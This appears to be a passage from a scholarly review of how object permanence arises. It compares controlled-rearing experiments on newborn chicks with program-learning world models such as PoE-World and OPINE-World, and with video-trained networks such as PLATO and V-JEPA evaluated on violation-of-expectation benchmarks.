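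Researchers can't remove the months of experience that human infants have before a test. Chicks don't pose this problem because they can walk and search within days of hatching. They also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they see and trying to rejoin it when it goes away. A researcher who hatches chicks in the dark can therefore choose everything they see, then use the imprinted object as the thing they search for.

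For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues raised each chick alone in a plain white box, where monitors on two opposite walls displayed a virtual room. The researchers wore night-vision goggles so they could carry the chicks to the boxes in darkness. They chose grain as food because a heap of grain does not hold together as an object does.

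In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a red, three-lobed object that moved around the otherwise empty virtual room, so it never passed behind anything. Testing began on the fifth day. Whenever a chick walked up to the object, a screen rose from the floor on each side of it. On some trials, the object moved behind one of the screens. On others, one of the screens slid over the object and back, apparently taking the object with it. The object then stayed out of sight for two minutes while a camera recorded which screen the chick stayed near.

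The chicks preferred the correct screen on both kinds of trial. Their preference was strongest in the first minute and weak in the second. In the first minute, all eight reliably chose correctly when the object moved, and seven of the eight did so when the screen moved.

The experiment shows that chicks can search for a hidden object without having seen one thing pass behind another, but they could still have learned from other evidence that objects persist. A chick that turned its head away and back would usually find the object still there, and it could do this thousands of times in four days. The virtual object also moved to the opposite monitor every two hours, so the chicks had seen it disappear from one wall and appear on the other.

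### Chicks raised with the opposite rule

The second experiment provided direct counterevidence. Eight new chicks spent four days watching an object move behind one of two screens. The screens then dropped to show where the object was. Four chicks saw a natural world, where the object was always behind the screen it had gone behind. The other four saw an unnatural world, where it was always behind the opposite screen, as in Liu and Xu's animations. Each chick saw thousands of these events, and the rule was equally reliable in both worlds.

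In the test, the object went behind one of the screens, and the screens stayed up. Chicks from both worlds spent more time near the screen that hid the object. The table gives the statistics for both experiments. In it, t compares the chicks' average preference with no preference, and the number in brackets after t is one less than the number of chicks. The probability of a result at least this extreme if chicks had no preference is p, and d is the size of the preference in standard deviations.

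| Chicks and test | Full two minutes | First minute |
|---|---|---|
| No occlusion, object moves | t(7) = 6.52, p = .0003, d = 2.31 | t(7) = 8.29, p = .0001, d = 2.93 |
| No occlusion, screen moves | t(7) = 4.10, p = .005, d = 1.45 | t(7) = 3.87, p = .006, d = 1.37 |
| Natural world | t(3) = 4.58, p = .02, d = 2.29 | t(3) = 11.18, p = .002, d = 5.59 |
| Unnatural world | t(3) = 4.01, p = .03, d = 2.00 | t(3) = 4.97, p = .02, d = 2.48 |

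A learner that only fitted its data should have done the opposite in the unnatural world. Suppose that it considers two rules, "the object stays behind the screen it went behind" and "the object switches to the other screen". Each rule allows for exceptions with probability ε. After n switches, the odds in favour of staying are

odds after n switches = starting odds × (ε ÷ (1 − ε))ⁿ

If ε is 0.1, every switch divides the odds by nine. A learner that began by favouring "stays" by a million to one would change its mind after seven switches. If the switching rule took 20 more symbols to write, and each symbol divided the prior by ten, the learner would change its mind after 21. To still favour "stays" after 1,000 switches, it would need starting odds of more than 10^954 to 1. A learner that expected an exception 49% of the time would still need about 2 × 10^17 to 1.

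A prior this strong is hard to tell apart from a hypothesis space that leaves out the switching rule. Fränken and colleagues' primitives nearly leave it out. They don't include an "if", so a program that moves an object steadily while it is visible and makes it jump once it is hidden would have to be very roundabout. A program learner with these primitives might therefore behave like the chicks, but only because of the primitives the modeller supplied.

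The calculation assumes that the learner treats hiding as a separate problem with its own rule. But a chick in the unnatural world also spent hours watching the object move smoothly towards the screens and turn on the spot. A learner looking for one rule for all motion would find that smooth movement explained almost everything it saw, and might dismiss the jumps as errors. It would do this only if it paid little attention to its errors, because they were perfectly regular. Fränken and colleagues' model searches whatever its best program leaves unexplained, so it should notice thousands of identical jumps.

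### What the searching measures

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence is a core inductive bias of vision, develops before hatching and resists change. The most serious problem with the second experiment is that a simpler habit would produce the same result. A chick that runs to where it last saw the object will end up at the "natural" screen in both worlds, whether or not it expects the object to be there. It could even have learned the switching rule and still be drawn to the spot where the object vanished.

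The first experiment partly rules out this habit. When the screen moved, the chicks had last seen the object in the middle of the room, yet they went to the screen that had covered it. But Wood and colleagues did not run those trials with chicks from the unnatural world. They could also analyze the earliest test trials separately, because each chick completed about 1,660 trials on average and the object never reappeared in any of them, so a chick that started with the switching rule would have had plenty of time to lose it. Recording where chicks look just before the screens drop would be better still, since it would measure prediction as eye tracking does with infants.

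Although the samples were small, Wood and colleagues ran enough trials per chick to test each animal separately. All eight chicks in the second experiment reliably preferred the natural screen in the first minute, so it would be surprising if most other chicks of this breed preferred the unnatural one. But with only four chicks in each world, the experiment can't rule out that the unnatural world weakened the preference somewhat. It therefore better supports the claim that the counterevidence failed to reverse the chicks' behaviour than the claim that it had no effect.

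### Where a fixed expectation could come from

An expectation present at hatching can still be learned. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. Wood and colleagues describe these waves as bounded, cohesive and moving on connected paths, much like objects. Connections between brain cells also tend to strengthen when the cells fire in close succession, which favours patterns that change gradually. In simulations, neural networks that combine such waves with this kind of learning develop useful starting assumptions for vision. Wood and colleagues speculate that a critical period, after which some circuits stop changing, then protects these assumptions from later evidence.

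If so, a general learning rule would have acquired the expectation, as Fränken and colleagues suggest, but before the animal had seen any object, using training data that its own nervous system produced. Spelke makes a similar suggestion about spontaneous brain activity before birth. The waves would provide better training in continuity and cohesion than in occlusion, since nothing in the retina passes behind anything else. A learner would still have to extend the lesson to hidden objects. Researchers could test the proposal by disrupting the waves before hatching and then running the same search task.

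It is unclear whether these findings apply to human infants. Johnson describes an experiment in which chicks imprinted on a partly hidden triangle and later preferred a whole triangle to one made of the visible fragments. Most studies suggest that human newborns see only the fragments, and adult pigeons seem to do the same. A chick has to follow its mother almost at once, so it may need working expectations about objects on its first day, while a human infant can wait. Wood and colleagues leave open how far their result extends to animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly.

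Experience affects object permanence even in chicks. In *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence* (2019), Prasad, Wood and Wood reported that chicks need to see objects moving slowly and continuously to develop object permanence. According to Wood and colleagues, chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place have impaired object permanence, but jumps behind a screen have no such effect. Chicks with a completely fixed expectation would be unaffected by either kind of jump, while chicks that simply fitted their data would be affected by both.

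The difference makes sense if chicks base their expectations about hidden objects on how visible objects move. Johnson and Shuwairi's four-month-olds also fit this explanation, since they got better at anticipating a hidden ball after watching a visible one, but not after watching it disappear and return. The six-month-olds who learned the bent path fit less well, because the turn always happened out of sight. However, a ball that turns under a cover still follows a connected path, whereas the chicks' object did not. Perhaps young animals revise their expectations about the direction of hidden motion much more readily than their expectation that the motion is continuous. An eye-tracking experiment could test this in six-month-olds by using a ball that goes behind one screen and always comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.

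## Program learners in richer environments

Fränken and colleagues' model explained ten-frame scenes containing one or two blocks. Infants see many things at once, which collide, turn and affect each other. Video games are closer to what infants see, and since 2024 researchers have built program learners for them. Most of these systems use a language model to write programs instead of searching for them at random.

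### A language model proposes and the data decide

Random search rarely finds long programs, and even a rule such as "a player who touches a ladder and presses up rises four pixels per step" is long when built from simple operations. A language model trained on human text and code can write plausible rules of this kind immediately. Many will be wrong, so the learner checks them against its observations and keeps those that predict the observations well. In Bayesian terms, the language model largely replaces the prior by determining which programs the learner considers, while the learner still uses the likelihood to choose among them.

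WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, has a language model write one Python program for the whole environment and repair it whenever it contradicts an observation. This works in small grid worlds but scales badly, because a single program has to correctly predict everything in the environment.

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into hundreds of small programs, each encoding one regularity. One program might make the player die on touching a skull, and another might set the player's speed when the joystick points left. The language model, GPT-4o, takes a short stretch of play as a list of changes and generates possible reasons for them in English. It then turns each reason into a Python function. Ten versions of this procedure run in parallel and cover different kinds of regularity, such as how objects move when left alone, what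 happens when they touch, and when they appear or disappear.

### How PoE-World combines its programs

Each small program, or expert, gives a probability for every possible next value of the property it describes. Most of the probability goes to the value the program computes, and a little goes to every other value in case the program is wrong. A program that has nothing to say about a property treats all its values as equally likely. PoE-World multiplies the experts' probabilities together, after raising each to the power of its own weight θ:

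P(next frame | history) ∝ P₁(next frame)^θ₁ × P₂(next frame)^θ₂ × …

An invented example shows what the weights do. Suppose a ball's speed in the next frame can be −1, 0 or 1, and the ball is now moving at 1. One expert, "balls keep their speed", gives 90% to a speed of 1 and 5% to each of the others. Another, "balls that touch a paddle turn back", gives 90% to −1 and 5% to each of the others when the ball is touching a paddle, and is neutral otherwise. If both weights are 1 and the ball is touching a paddle, the model gives 49% to a speed of 1 and 49% to −1. If the second expert's weight rises to 2, the model gives 94% to −1. Away from a paddle, the second expert is neutral whatever its weight, so the ball still has a 90% chance of keeping its speed.

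PoE-World chooses the expert weights that make the observed frames most probable, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. It then deletes every expert whose weight is below 0.01, and repeats the procedure when new observations arrive. The score does not include program length. The penalty partly serves as an Occam's razor by discouraging experts that add nothing, but the preference for sensible rules over bizarre ones comes mostly from GPT-4o.

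### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and jump a rolling skull to reach a key, and scores nothing before that. For each game, PoE-World saw a demonstration of less than a minute, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge never reached the key. It then played for up to 3,000 steps, using a planner that tried out moves inside the learned model. The researchers also built a Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a rearranged Montezuma's Revenge with more skulls and ladders, and gave PoE-World no demonstration of either.

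| Player | Pong | Three-ball Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Rearranged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves directly | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Trial-and-error learner (PPO), 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial-and-error learner (PPO), 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

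The Pong scores are the difference in points at the end, so PoE-World still lost by about 21 to 9. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means that PoE-World got the key. It needed several attempts, because single attempts succeeded only five times in nine, but no other method got the key at all. Its model is a rough simulator. On random frames from the game, it predicted the complete next frame 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder, whose model let the player fly around the room.

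The three-ball game is the most relevant to infants. PoE-World's rules apply to every object of a type, so what it learned about one ball also applied to the other two. Fränken and colleagues' model cannot generalize this way because it has a separate rule for each scene. Program learning can therefore produce general expectations about new objects from less than a minute of video, at least when the learner is given each object's type.

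### Learning from a single life

In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried a harder setting. Their system, OneLife, plays one episode of a survival game without rewards or goals. The game has zombies, trees and tools, and much of what happens in it depends on chance. It is a version of Crafter that the researchers rebuilt so that the learner can read the game's entire state.

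A language model plays the episode, instructed to discover as many of the game's mechanics as it can. It starts with the information that such games tend to have hostile creatures and things to collect and craft, but not that zombies chase the player or that a pickaxe needs wood. For each recorded change, the system then prompts a language model for a law that would explain it. A law has a precondition, such as "the player moves right and the way is clear", and an effect. OneLife combines laws in a weighted product much as PoE-World does, but it leaves out any law whose precondition fails, and fitting adjusts only the weights of laws that applied.

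To test the model, Khan and colleagues gave it a state, an action and 7 to 11 possible outcomes. One was the true outcome, and the others broke the game's rules, for example by letting the player make a tool without the materials or by moving a creature somewhere it could not have reached.

| Method | True outcome ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 0.322 |
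| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's way of fitting weights | 10.8% | 0.351 |
| OneLife's laws without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 |

The mean reciprocal rank gives 1 for ranking the true outcome first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. OneLife beat the version with PoE-World's fitting method on 16 of 23 scenarios. This compares only the fitting methods, because PoE-World's way of proposing programs works only for Atari games, so Khan and colleagues replaced it with OneLife's. OneLife also picked the better of two plans in all three planning tests, but it ranked the true outcome first less than one time in five.

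The ranking test resembles a violation-of-expectation experiment. A creature that teleports, like a ball that jumps between two screens, breaks the principle that things move on connected paths. The model's probabilities also provide a measure of surprise, which Fränken and colleagues' learning curves do not. But the scores pool teleporting with illegal crafting and other errors, so they can't show whether OneLife learned this principle.

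### Games with hidden rules

In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) returned to using a single program, this time for games in which the same visible scene can behave in different ways. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the object data leave out the edges of platforms and the points where a player can step onto a ladder. Mind-Studio selects moments of play with unusual changes, giving extra weight to objects that appear or disappear. A language model then uses those moments, along with a "skill file" describing the game's objects, actions and layout, to write a complete simulator.

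Dong and colleagues measured how often a model predicted the player's exact position after holding one action for several frames. With one language model as the planner, Mind-Studio correctly predicted the position for 48.7% of the actions it chose in Montezuma's Revenge, and PoE-World for 0.3%. However, both reached five of the eight subgoals, as did a language model that guessed the outcomes without writing any program. On states from random play, Mind-Studio was right 16% of the time and PoE-World 5%.

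Much of Mind-Studio's knowledge comes from the skill file. In a simpler one-step test, removing the file lowered accuracy from 46% to 24% with one language model and from 35% to 14% with another, but hardly changed it with a third.

### Revising the list of objects

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that has to make its own list of objects, which all the systems above are given at the start. It plays the puzzle games in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where it receives only images and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. A language model writes code that divides each image into objects and assigns them types, and more code that predicts what each action does. It also keeps notes in English about ideas too uncertain to program. Whenever the code fails to reproduce the observations so far, the model revises it, including the part that picks out the objects.

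A table of past effects helps the system notice that its categories are wrong. For every combination of object type, action and circumstances, it counts what happened. The games have no randomness, so a combination with mixed results must lump together cases that differ in some way. Suppose that clicking a grey tile turned it red six times and did nothing four times. OPINE-World looks for a property that separates these cases, and might find that only tiles next to a wall turn red. It then decides what to explore by giving each combination the score

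1 − (count of the most common result) ÷ (1 + number of observations)

The mixed group of ten scores 0.45. After the split, the two consistent groups score 0.14 and 0.20, while a tile the player has clicked only once scores 0.5. High scores show where another experiment is most useful.

With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4% on a measure that compares its number of actions with people's, while the same language model on its own scored 1.5%. With GPT-5.5, the system completed 21 games. Without the table of effects, the Opus version completed 12. In nine games where the two Opus versions progressed differently, the full system observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449, though each could model nearly everything it had seen. Unlike a four-month-old watching events on a stage, both versions could run experiments, and the reduced version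 fell behind because it ran fewer useful ones.

OPINE-World can start with the wrong objects and correct them when its predictions fail. A learner can therefore escape the danger Köhler described, that its first way of picking out objects tends to perpetuate itself. The danger is still real, since Courtis and colleagues also found that programs organised strictly around object types sometimes committed to bad types early and were hard to repair. Escaping it, however, depends on a language model that encodes a human's idea of what an object might be.

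### What the data format already contains

| System | Where its objects come from | What it cannot see | Where persistence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | An extractor lists them with types and identity numbers | Some conditions, such as how long the player has been falling | The format, since an object leaves the list only when something deletes it |
| OneLife | The game's complete internal state | Nothing | The format, since the state includes every object at every step |
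| Mind-Studio | An extractor and the skill file | Boundaries and internal conditions | The format, which has a lasting slot for each object |
| OPINE-World | Code that a language model writes and revises | The rules, the goal and whatever the image leaves out | Partly the learning loop, which matches objects between images, and partly the language model's code |

The extractor for Atari locates objects from the game's memory instead of its picture, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for both games. Because it reads memory, it can list an object that is hidden behind another, so PoE-World's learner never has to decide whether an object that reappears is the same one that disappeared. Rigidity is also built in, because a PoE-World program can change an object's speed or delete it but cannot change its size or shape.

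In these papers, "partially observable" usually means that the learner can't see a rule, a boundary or a timer, whereas in a study of infants it would mean that an object is hidden behind a screen. The Apperception Engine's 20 puzzles are closer to the infant case, although that system also assumes that objects persist.

PoE-World would still be a good starting point for a fair test, because its programs can create and delete objects. Researchers could remove an object from the list whenever another covers it, and give whatever emerges a new identity number. The learner could then describe the scene as one object ending and another beginning, which Fränken and colleagues' primitives may not allow. If it came to prefer a single lasting object because that predicted the reappearance better, the format would no longer explain the result, though the language model still might.

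### Why a language model cannot stand in for an infant

A language model is trained on text written by people who already know that objects persist. That text includes the code of many games, which updates an object's position and leaves its other properties unchanged. The model is therefore biased toward persistence before it sees any frames of a moving ball. Asked to explain a few such frames, it will suggest "add the speed to the position" long before it suggests that one ball ended and another began.

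Chan and Cotterell's bound gives an estimate of how much data this saves. For an error rate of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, a program with a prior of 1 in 10⁴⁰ needs about 950 examples. If a language model raises the prior to 1 in 1,000, about 100 are enough, because written records of human experience take the place of the other 850.

The learner gets some of this knowledge from names. The prompts for PoE-World refer to players, ladders and conveyor belts, and Pong and Montezuma's Revenge are so old and famous that GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included descriptions of them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that WorldCoder's models of Montezuma's Revenge included bullets, which the game does not have, and suggest that WorldCoder has no easy way to discount the faulty parts of a program. The bullets probably came from the name of the joystick button, FIRE. Replacing the names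 with meaningless labels would remove this source of knowledge, but not what the model has learned about objects in general.

The language model's knowledge is not enough by itself. When the model chose moves directly, it did no better than random play in Pong and never reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge. The improvement came from writing rules down, testing them and planning with them, which are general steps. The game results therefore support one part of the case for program induction, that it can assemble many rules into a working model of a complicated scene. They don't show that it can do this without a prior full of human knowledge about objects.

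Someone who favours a general learner could reply that a language model is one, since it begins with no primitives for objects and acquires its knowledge by predicting text. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that only a specialised system could represent objects. But infants of three and a half months cannot read, and the proposal was that they learn from a few observations of moving objects. A relevant experiment would need a proposer whose knowledge also came from such observations, perhaps one like NEO, which derives its primitives from observed changes.

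A program learner without a language model can still get core knowledge from another source. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which uses no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress its data. Case and Danger gave it pattern-matchers based on "core knowledge" priors to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

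### ARC-AGI and the assumption of objects

François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test how well a system solves unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games that come without instructions. To measure reasoning rather than general knowledge, the problems are meant to require only what people have from very early in life, including the idea that a scene consists of objects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as containing only "core knowledge priors".

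Machines now score very well on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with what Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, calls a special test setup. In September, ARC Prize had reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapted setup and 62.7% with the standard one. Smaller systems that write and test programs score somewhat lower. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 for agents that ran offline on an open model.

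The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores probably has little to do with objects. ARC Prize explained that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking where things were. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing advocate of such symbolic models, welcomed this but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system produces them or how robust they are.

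A perfect score is good evidence that a system has some working equivalent of the idea of an object, since these games would be hard to finish without one. It doesn't show how anyone acquires that idea, because the benchmark presupposes it. Researchers could at least measure how strongly a model expects an object to reappear from behind the wall that hid it. They could modify a game so that every object came out from behind a different wall, as in the chicks' unnatural world, and count how many examples the model needed before it planned accordingly.

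## Neural networks trained on video

The program learners in the previous section store their rules as code and get much of their information about objects from a language model. A neural network trained only on video has no coded rules and no language model to draw on. It stores what it learns across millions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule. If such a network comes to expect objects to persist and keep their shape, then a learner can acquire these expectations without searching for programs.

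### Prediction error as surprise

A network can't look longer at a strange event, so researchers use its prediction error instead. The network receives the start of a video and predicts what comes next. Its "surprise" is the distance between that prediction and the rest of the video. As in violation-of-expectation studies of infants, researchers then compare two events that differ in one physical respect:

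score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

A positive score counts as correct, so guessing gives 50%.

The physically possible and impossible videos need careful matching. In one test, a possible video shows a ball rolling behind two pillars and appearing in the gap between them. A second possible video shows the pillars with no ball. Researchers cut and rejoin these two videos to make two impossible ones. In one, the ball goes behind the first pillar and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap. In the other, a ball appears only in the gap. The impossible videos contain the same frames as the possible ones, and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a network can tell them apart only by using information from before the ball disappeared.

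This method avoids some problems with looking times, since networks don't get bored or need habituating. But prediction error also rises when an event is merely hard to predict. The surprise measure suggested earlier for the program learner was the negative logarithm of an image's probability. Unlike a simple distance between the predicted and actual images, it allows for uncertainty, because a learner can divide its probability among several possible outcomes.

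### PLATO, a network that starts with objects

Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind used tests of this kind in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. Their network, PLATO, receives each video frame with outlines marking which pixels belong to which object and labels identifying the same object across frames. It compresses each object into 16 numbers and predicts that object's next 16 from the history of all the objects. A comparison network compresses the whole frame into 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight object slots, without separating the objects.

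| Concept | PLATO | Network without object structure |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness (including shape) | 66% | 49% |

PLATO did better on every concept, but its two lowest scores were for persistence and unchangeableness. It also transferred to another group's animations of Baillargeon's rotating screen, where its error was larger for the impossible event in 97% of cases in one version and 79% in another.

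The outlines alone do not explain these results, because PLATO showed no effect before training. Object structure may mainly help a network generalise. In preliminary work, Piloto and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the two kinds of network when the training videos resembled the tests.

Piloto and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the amount of training. They put the full set of 300,000 clips at about 52 days of visual experience, which is about 15 seconds per clip. They also report clear effects from 50,000 clips, which they put at 28 hours, or about two seconds per clip. At 15 seconds per clip, 50,000 clips would last about 208 hours.

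### V-JEPA, a network that starts without them

V-JEPA, which Meta released in 2024, receives no outlines or labels. During training, the system hides large blocks of a video. An encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor uses these to estimate the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces for the hidden parts. Because the system predicts these numbers instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the flutter of individual leaves.

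In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on three sets of videos it had not seen in training. V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel. A network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks.

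A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 86% on the object permanence test in IntPhys and 84% on the shape constancy test, while untrained networks scored about 51% and 52%. Unlike the infant experiments with stacked blocks, the shape constancy test directly measures whether a learner expects an object to keep its shape. V-JEPA did not reliably outperform untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions. For every system, Garrido and colleagues chose the amount of preceding video that gave the best score, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

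V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every property tested after training on only 128 hours of unique video. However, training repeated that video about 2,000 times, for a total of about 30 years of viewing.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require built-in core knowledge. Their evidence is stronger than PLATO's because V-JEPA must learn its own representation of objects. In Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025), the cognitive scientist Micha Heilbron similarly called it compelling that expectations about physics can be learned at all. But V-JEPA does have an inductive bias, because it is trained to fill in hidden regions from visible ones. This resembles the imputation step in Fränken and colleagues' program learner.

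### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding benchmark of 1,416 videos with realistic lighting and, in many scenes, a moving camera. Every scene involves occlusion and tests permanence, constant properties, continuity or solidity. The table compares accuracy on the old and new benchmarks.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
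| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (predicts video) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The gap between people and the 2025 models is larger than it looks. People rated one video at a time, while the prediction networks compared two, which is easier. Each model's main-set score is also its best from several runs with different settings.

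Bordes and colleagues suggest that limited memory is part of the problem. The videos last about ten seconds, and objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks, but V-JEPA 2 can process only a few seconds at a time.

The human scores on IntPhys 2 come from adults, so they do not show how infants would do. Four-month-olds seem to lose track of a small ball that passes behind a wide screen for two thirds of a second, and they might also do badly on this benchmark. A network that fails it could therefore still be a model of young infants.

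Later work suggests that the networks contain more information than their prediction errors indicate. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal numbers of several unmodified networks. The best classifier ranked both possible videos above both impossible ones in 73.9% of IntPhys 2 scenes, compared with about 17% for guessing. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, and a network may contain information it does not use in its own predictions.

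### What the error responds to

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested directly whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden object. They showed the model a ball moving in a straight line, hid the strip the ball was travelling along, and had the predictor fill it in. They checked whether the result was closer to the encoder's output for a strip with a ball or for an empty one.

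Xie and Alanwar tested three sizes of the network. The middle-sized one favoured the ball in 92% of scenes just after it disappeared, and in none about 0.3 seconds later. For the largest, the share fell from 98% to 17%. The middle-sized network kept a stationary ball in 41% of scenes on average. When they also hid most of the surroundings, as V-JEPA 2's training does, the middle-sized network kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two lost it within 0.3 seconds.

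The network that lost track of the ball still scored 84.2% on IntPhys. After another 3,000 training steps on animated containers, its score rose to 93.3%, and the share of scenes in which it predicted that a ball would stay in a closed box rose from 5% to 100%. Training without containers also improved the IntPhys score. A network can therefore do well on the benchmark without continuing to predict that a hidden object is still there.

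Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, found a problem familiar from the rotating-screen experiment. They animated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Of the four combinations, only stopping at the platform and falling through the opening are physically possible.

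V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping with both the platform and the opening, so the possible event had the larger error when there was a platform. An experiment with only the opening would have made the network look as if it understood support. Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to set a fixed error threshold for calling an event impossible, and this threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos.

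*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a network's error rose when objects jumped to random places. Hristov and colleagues found that changing colours without changing the simulated physics also raised the error in that network and in others of the same kind.

Researchers can check a network's surprise by seeing where in the video it occurs. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible. For a partly trained V-JEPA network, the whole-frame and marked-area scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the whole-frame score was correct only because of differences elsewhere in the picture, since the error in the marked area was larger for the possible event.

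These findings weaken the claim that a high score shows an expectation about objects, but not the claim that networks learn something about objects. Researchers can better support the first claim by separating the effects of motion from those of impossibility, as Hristov and colleagues did, and by measuring error where the violation occurs.

### Learning from a child's view

Internet videos contain camera work and editing, and they show far more variety than an infant sees. Researchers have therefore trained networks on recordings from cameras worn by children. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) used SAYCam, 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. It compared four networks on IntPhys 2.

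| Network | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | The same head-camera recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours | 52% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount or kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggest that networks may also need information about the child's own movements. The conclusion is reasonable for these networks and this benchmark. But when every network scores near chance, the comparison can't show which data are better for learning simpler expectations.

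The networks also differed greatly in how much training they received. Xu and Cai calculate that the SAYCam network processed about 260 hours of clips in total, whereas the tutorial network processed the equivalent of 30 years. When Xu and Cai trained V-JEPA for longer on BabyView, a larger set of head-camera recordings, it processed about 1,500 hours of clips, still less than 1% as much as the tutorial network. Its accuracy stayed near 50% on Piloto and colleagues' tests and reached only the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

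Letting a model act on the world may not be a simple remedy either. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained a language model that accepts images to move blocks by trial and error. It earned almost the maximum reward of 20 for centring the top block of a tower, but about −0.15 when the block started on the floor beside the tower. A model trained on examples of correct moves did no better. But choosing a number and receiving a reward is a very limited form of interaction, so this experiment is weak evidence about infants, who handle objects all day.

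Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, changed the learning method instead. Their network receives one full frame and a random 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later, and must predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the later patches are useful mainly as clues to how things have moved.

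After training, a simple procedure uses the network to find objects. It moves one small patch of the image and has the network predict the rest of the frame. If the patch belongs to a cup, the network predicts that the whole cup moves while the table stays still. The procedure counts everything that moves with the patch as one object. This suggests one way a general learner could discover which parts of an image belong together, a problem that Fränken and colleagues' model leaves to its visual codes.

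Aw and colleagues trained the network on 868 hours of BabyView recordings from 34 children, and separately on 132 hours from one child. The two versions performed similarly on most tasks, as did a third that received the single child's recordings once, roughly in order of the child's age. The network trained on all 34 children judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy. On a test in which a hand moves one or two objects, it scored close to 100% in most categories, including whether an object holds together and what happens when its support moves, but a V-JEPA 2 network trained on the same recordings did not.

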